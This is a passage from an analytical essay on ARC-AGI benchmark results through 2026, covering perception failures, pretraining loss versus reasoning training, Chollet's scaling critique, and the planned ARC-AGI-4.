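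### Wrong answers from misread grids

Misreading, by contrast, makes models look worse at reasoning than they are. The clearest cases come from puzzles shown as images. In 2023 Mitchell's group had found that GPT-4 scored well below people on ConceptARC. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that the version of the model that could see images did substantially worse than the text version. By 2025 o3 had passed the human average in text, scoring 77% without tools, but it scored only 6% with images.

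When o3 could use Python to analyse the pictures, its image score rose to 29%. Under those conditions it stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids, so it sometimes understood a puzzle but failed to produce the answer. The difference was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stated the intended rule for 24% and got only 6% right. The models often couldn't tell how many rows and columns a grid had.

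In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate perception from reasoning. They had a model describe each picture in words, one picture at a time so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a collection of puzzles with 5 by 5 grids, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a test of cause and effect, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers attributed about 80% of failures to perception.

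These results are good evidence that poor vision lowered those models' scores, but they don't show that the models' reasoning was sound. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed four fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles, and the researchers attributed about a third of the failures they examined to faulty reasoning. Describing a picture also gives a model more text to reason with, so better perception may not explain the whole gain.

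Text also causes difficulties, as Bober-Irizar's enlarged puzzles showed. In earlier work with Llama and GPT-4, he found that letting a model read the grids by columns as well as by rows could as much as double its score. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that text loses the two-dimensional layout, while an image model cuts the picture into patches that may not line up with the cells.

The finding about text explains little about the best current models. They score about 95% on ARC-AGI-2, whose grids are generally larger than those earlier models failed on, and they could not do that if they still lost track of a few hundred digits. The finding about images may also be out of date, because it comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Both findings still matter for interpreting the low scores before 2025.

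### People have practised too

Adults come to ARC after decades of looking at objects, moving them and noticing patterns, so it may seem unfair to hold a model's preparation against it. Wang and colleagues point out that coloured grids suit human vision, and that the same puzzle is far harder for people when written as lists of digits.

People do worse when a puzzle comes in an unfamiliar format, much as GPT-5.2 did when symbols replaced the digits. This similarity weakens a contrast drawn by Chollet and colleagues, who find it strange that a model's reasoning depends on what it knows because, in their view, human reasoning does not.

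Chollet can reply that everyday experience teaches people about objects and space, which he openly assumes solvers understand, but not the rule of any particular puzzle. A model trained on millions of ARC-like puzzles may have practised that rule. The study by Ahn and colleagues supports his claim about people, since its participants did not become more accurate with practice.

This is a good reply when a system was trained on ARC-like puzzles, as the 2025 contest winner openly was. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know how much such training contributed to the score. The companies could find out by training a version of a model without ARC-like puzzles and testing both versions, a comparison missing from the o3 result in 2024.

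## Do the results refute the critique of scaling?

People have drawn three claims from the low ARC scores. The high scores refute the first, that systems built on language models cannot pass the test, since such systems can pass all three versions. The second, that larger pretraining runs would not be enough on their own, has held up so far, although it has faced few real tests. The third, that such systems learn less efficiently than people, is now false if we ignore the training that comes before the test, but probably true if we count it.

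### Pretraining on its own

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best available test of the first claim, because it was much larger than earlier models but had no reasoning training. The Decoder reports that Chollet uses it this way, arguing that it reached only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 despite the massive increase in size. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

We can compare this with how much better GPT-4.5 was at predicting text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, because testers measure it on the raw pretrained network. It therefore lets us separate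 the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning.

The losses and capability scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores use AECI, an index that Anthropic calculates from a range of tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 5% |
| o1 (high) | 0.904 | 142.5 | 32% |
| o3 (released version, medium) | 0.902 | 149 | 53% |
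| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | about 10% |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same pretrained network or on very similar ones. Reasoning training and longer answers then raised the ARC score from 5% to 32%. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the others, but both reasoning models scored far higher on ARC.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, which is more than a year's progress at the average rate for OpenAI's models, and it came with a gain of about five points on ARC. The rate comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted trend lines to the models' losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

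OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed loss as a common yardstick for developers and safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes loss under this proposal as a central measure of a model's intelligence. GPT-4.5 is more intelligent than o3 by that measure, but o3 scores higher on ARC.

This is good evidence for the first claim, but it covers a small range of losses, and Chollet's claim was about any amount of pretraining. A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would reach 85% once the loss had fallen by another 0.42, which would take 19 years at the old rate. But since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster, and at that rate it would take less than three years. Two points are far too few for a forecast, and test scores rarely rise in a straight line. Still, the claim could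 be false, and a company could check by testing its latest pretrained network on ARC before any reasoning training.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and with reasoning effort set to "none", but this is not such a test. OpenAI had already trained the model with reinforcement learning, and the model may have done its reasoning in its visible replies.

### Systems built on language models

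The second claim, that no system built on a language model would pass, is false, but Chollet never made it. He did call language models an off-ramp from the path to AGI, and the best case against his critique concerns that remark. The leading companies passed his tests without abandoning language models, by adding another stage of training to their pretrained models. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) notes that refinement loops still need an underlying model with knowledge of the field, so pretraining was part of the solution.

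By the end of 2026, a small network trained from scratch, without a language model, had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, when the best commercial models scored about 95%. Systems without a language model have received far less money and attention, so we can't tell how well they would have done with equal support. Still, systems built on language models, an approach Chollet considered a detour, reached high scores first.

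Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* goes further, and cites the solving of ARC-AGI-3 within six months as support for its title. But the consultancy uses "competent AGI" to mean a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision and can't reliably fill the gaps in its own knowledge. Chollet's standard is much higher, so he could accept everything Forrester says about the models and still deny that they are AGI.

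Chollet has a reply to the ARC-AGI-2 results. According to a press report quoted by wjfox and funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computation in 2025 to train models for that test, generating extra training data from the public puzzles. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing" because the developer tries to guess every possible task in advance. His 2024 prediction explicitly excluded scores obtained this way.

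The exclusion was fair, since Chollet stated it beforehand, but outsiders can't tell when it applies because they can't see the training data. It also helps his case less with ARC-AGI-3. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, so a developer would have had to guess much of what they involved, though practice on invented games could still have helped.

### Did the companies do what Chollet had asked for?

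Chollet's supporters can point out that scores were low until developers added reasoning training and let models compute for longer at test time. When o3's result appeared, Chollet credited the model with an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize (2025), announcing the second version of the test, called the first the only benchmark to pinpoint when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. Chollet later attributed the progress to a shift in 2024 towards "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies itself to solve a new problem (summarised by The Decoder).

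Other tests show a change at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster on three of its four measures. It can't say exactly why, because models began to use more test-time compute, developers relied more on reinforcement learning, and models started writing out their reasoning, all within a few months.

The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, reasoning training helped most with the kinds of work developers had prepared for, which is roughly what Chollet would expect.

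But the timing also supports the people Chollet was arguing with. The optimists whom Patel described in June 2024 already planned to add reinforcement learning, and they expected this to be much easier than Chollet did. OpenAI released its first reasoning model within three months of the interview and previewed o3 within six. ARC Prize now considers reasoning systems as important an invention as language models, but even if that is right, the optimists better predicted how long it would take.

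The companies' systems also differ from the guided program search that Chollet recommended. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, o3 was a single model that had learned to write out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra behaves more like the system he proposed, since it invents a symbolic notation for each game and writes route-finding programs if it has the tools. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues provided some support for explicit programs by showing that older models did very well on the public games when a harness made them write down the rules as code. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did about as well on the hidden games without that harness. Training may have produced the search that Chollet wanted engineers to build.

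### What counts as scaling now?

On its website, ARC Prize says that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence". If scaling means larger pretraining runs, the evidence so far supports that claim. If it also includes more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, the evidence is much less clear, because the models that passed the second and third tests use broadly the same methods as o3. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which doesn't show how much came from new ideas and how much from spending.

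The recent speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining may not be due to larger runs alone. On METR's trend line, the seven months from February 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's release in September would have brought as much improvement in loss as four years at the old rate. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) thinks that much of this was catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. In about March 2026, a model codenamed Spud combined two years of research, and the company had enough spare computing power to follow it quickly with larger runs. If so, better methods and larger runs arrived together, shortly before OpenAI's models passed the games.

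Anthropic's figures suggest that methods deserve more of the credit. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, though he still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures also show capability rising without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The comparison is a little rough, because Anthropic did not test every model under the same settings.

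"Better methods" can mean better training data or better designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published designs and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

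The distinction matters for Chollet's definition because a better collection of text may simply give the network more useful prior knowledge, whereas a better design is closer to an improvement in the learner. But Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on designs mattered little. They think it mainly helped by making larger training runs possible, since these otherwise tend to become unstable or run out of memory.

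Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason why the effects of scale and new methods are hard to separate. Many new methods help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, dividing a model into specialised sub-networks makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Someone who tested the idea only on the small run would think it nearly useless, and someone who enlarged the run without the idea would get a quarter of the benefit.

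No leading company has tried scaling alone in the strict sense of spending ever more on the same methods. Each new model combines more resources with new methods, most of them secret, so both sides can cite the results as support. To make the slogan testable, ARC Prize would have to say beforehand which changes count as new ideas and which as scaling.

### Learning as efficiently as people

The third claim was that systems built on language models learn new skills less efficiently than people. On 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter needed fewer moves than the typical person who finished the level, and ARC Prize concludes that it has surpassed people on this measure. The third claim is false if we rate the finished model on these games and count only what it experienced while playing.

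But Chollet's formula also accounts for priors and generalisation difficulty. A model trained on thousands of similar games could need few moves and still score poorly on the formula. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained its model on such games, so the move counts don't show that the model is more intelligent than people in Chollet's sense.

The claim looks much easier to defend if we rate the whole process of making a model. Patel and Han describe pretraining data in the hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person reading 300 words a minute, day and night, would need about 475,000 years to get through 100 trillion tokens. Most of that text has nothing to do with coloured grids, and the formula would not count it. People also take in a great deal through their eyes, which a word count leaves out. But these two corrections are unlikely to close so large a gap.

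A defender of language models can answer that a company trains a model once and then uses it for thousands of skills. This is a sensible way to judge an investment, but Chollet's formula counts the relevant prior knowledge again for every task, so reusing a model doesn't raise its score.

Several people who accept the recent scores still see learning from little data as the main unsolved problem. Vakde calls it the most important problem in AI today. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize suggested looking for a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. A system that separated them would presumably need much less training before it was given a new task.

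Cost is a weaker basis for the critique, since the 2019 formula does not include it. The cost gap between the model and people may also close. If prices fell tenfold, running GPT-6 Astra on the games would cost roughly as much as paying people to play them, and the cost of matching o3's score on the first test fell by much more than that in a year.

Models' dependence on outside help with memory may be a more important limit. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter but 49.8% with the Standard harness, where it had to rely on its own notes. People need no special arrangement to remember their reasoning.

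### Did the test move?

ARC Prize has released a harder test about every year since 2025, so critics can accuse it of moving the goalposts. The dates are good evidence against part of this charge. Chollet called the first version a work in progress when he published it in 2019, and his team began work on the second in late 2021, three years before o3's result. By December 2025, when the best verified score on the second was 54%, they had spent six months focused on the third. When they launched the third, they said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

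The foundation also made its strategy public. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, its president, Greg Kamradt, presented humans as the only demonstrated example of general intelligence. The foundation therefore looks for problems that people can solve and AI cannot. Under the criterion Chollet gave in December 2024, AGI arrives only when such problems run out, so publishing a new test after AI passes one is part of the plan.

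A fairer complaint is that the organisers have treated successes and failures differently. In 2024 they took the unclaimed prize as strong evidence that AGI needed new ideas. They have welcomed each pass as real progress, but have not changed their view on whether scaling alone is enough.

How long each version lasted is more informative:

| Version | Released | A score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
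| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By June 2026 | at most 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | about 6 months |

The first figure overstates how hard ARC-AGI-1 was, because few people worked on it before the prize. The third uses the adapter score; with the Standard harness, no model on the official leaderboard had passed 85% by early December 2026. Even so, machines are catching up with new tests much faster than they used to. By Chollet's own criterion, this is evidence that AGI is getting closer.

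The tests have also become harder for people. They succeeded in about two thirds of their attempts at ARC-AGI-2's test grids, but in only 42% of their attempts at ARC-AGI-3's public games. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a whole game takes more work than a single grid. But they suggest that designers may be running short of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines.

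### How the forecasts fared

Chollet and his colleagues made several predictions clear enough to check.

| When | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Chollet | A language model would probably not reach 80% on ARC within a year, unless its developers had prepared it for the test | o3 scored 87.5% six months later, after training on 300 public puzzles |
| December 2025 | ARC Prize | Accuracy of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 mainly needed engineering | Four competition entries passed 85% within a year |
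| December 2025 | ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas | GPT-6 Astra passed it with the adapter after six months, by methods that OpenAI has not fully published |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize | Machines might need many more moves than people, even in games they could finish | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels |

The successful forecast was about engineering. The two that failed most clearly, on o3 and on the number of moves, both underestimated the models. ARC Prize itself reported the second failure and says that forecast still holds for brute-force methods.

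Chollet's tone has changed more than his theory. In June 2024 he described language models as a diversion that had set AGI back by years. Six months later he told people to update all their intuitions about AI. In 2025 he still argued that pretraining had failed to produce general intelligence, and still expected future systems to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He also reviewed ARC Prize's September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra before publication. The post calls the model a "noticeable step-function change", though not AGI.

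Gary Marcus had less to revise because his position depended less on the test. In 2024 he had already said that passing ARC was not sufficient for AGI, a claim no ARC score could contradict.

### ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch a fourth version in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The foundation is also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

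ARC Prize explains this focus on its site by saying that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The part about discovery is out of date. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

According to Faisal, the organisers themselves cite this proof as an example of AI working exhaustively through a problem that people had already formalised. Solving a precisely stated problem does differ from deciding which problem is worth stating. But a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years probably required some new ideas, so the remaining gap is narrower than the foundation's wording implies.

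Whether ARC-AGI-4 will test the 2019 definition depends on how it scores answers. In Chollet's framework, every task has a scoring function, and its generalisation difficulty depends on the shortest program that scores well enough. A task with a definite goal that no known method can reach would fit this framework. It would require extreme generalisation, the highest level on his 2019 scale, so it would be a harder test of the same ability.

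If the task is instead to produce something original, with no fixed goal, the formula does not apply because there is no shortest solution for comparison. Models might do badly on such a task, but their scores would measure a different ability from the one Chollet defined in 2019, so low scores would not be a reason to discount the results on the first three versions.

The designers also want their tests to be easy for ordinary people, few of whom ever have an idea that is new to the world. They could test for ideas that are new only to the person having them, as when a child works out how to reach a toy with a stick. But if a model is trained on much of what people have written, its training data will already contain most simple ideas of this kind. To test it fairly, the designers would have to invent settings where familiar ideas fail but an ordinary person can still think of something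 that works.
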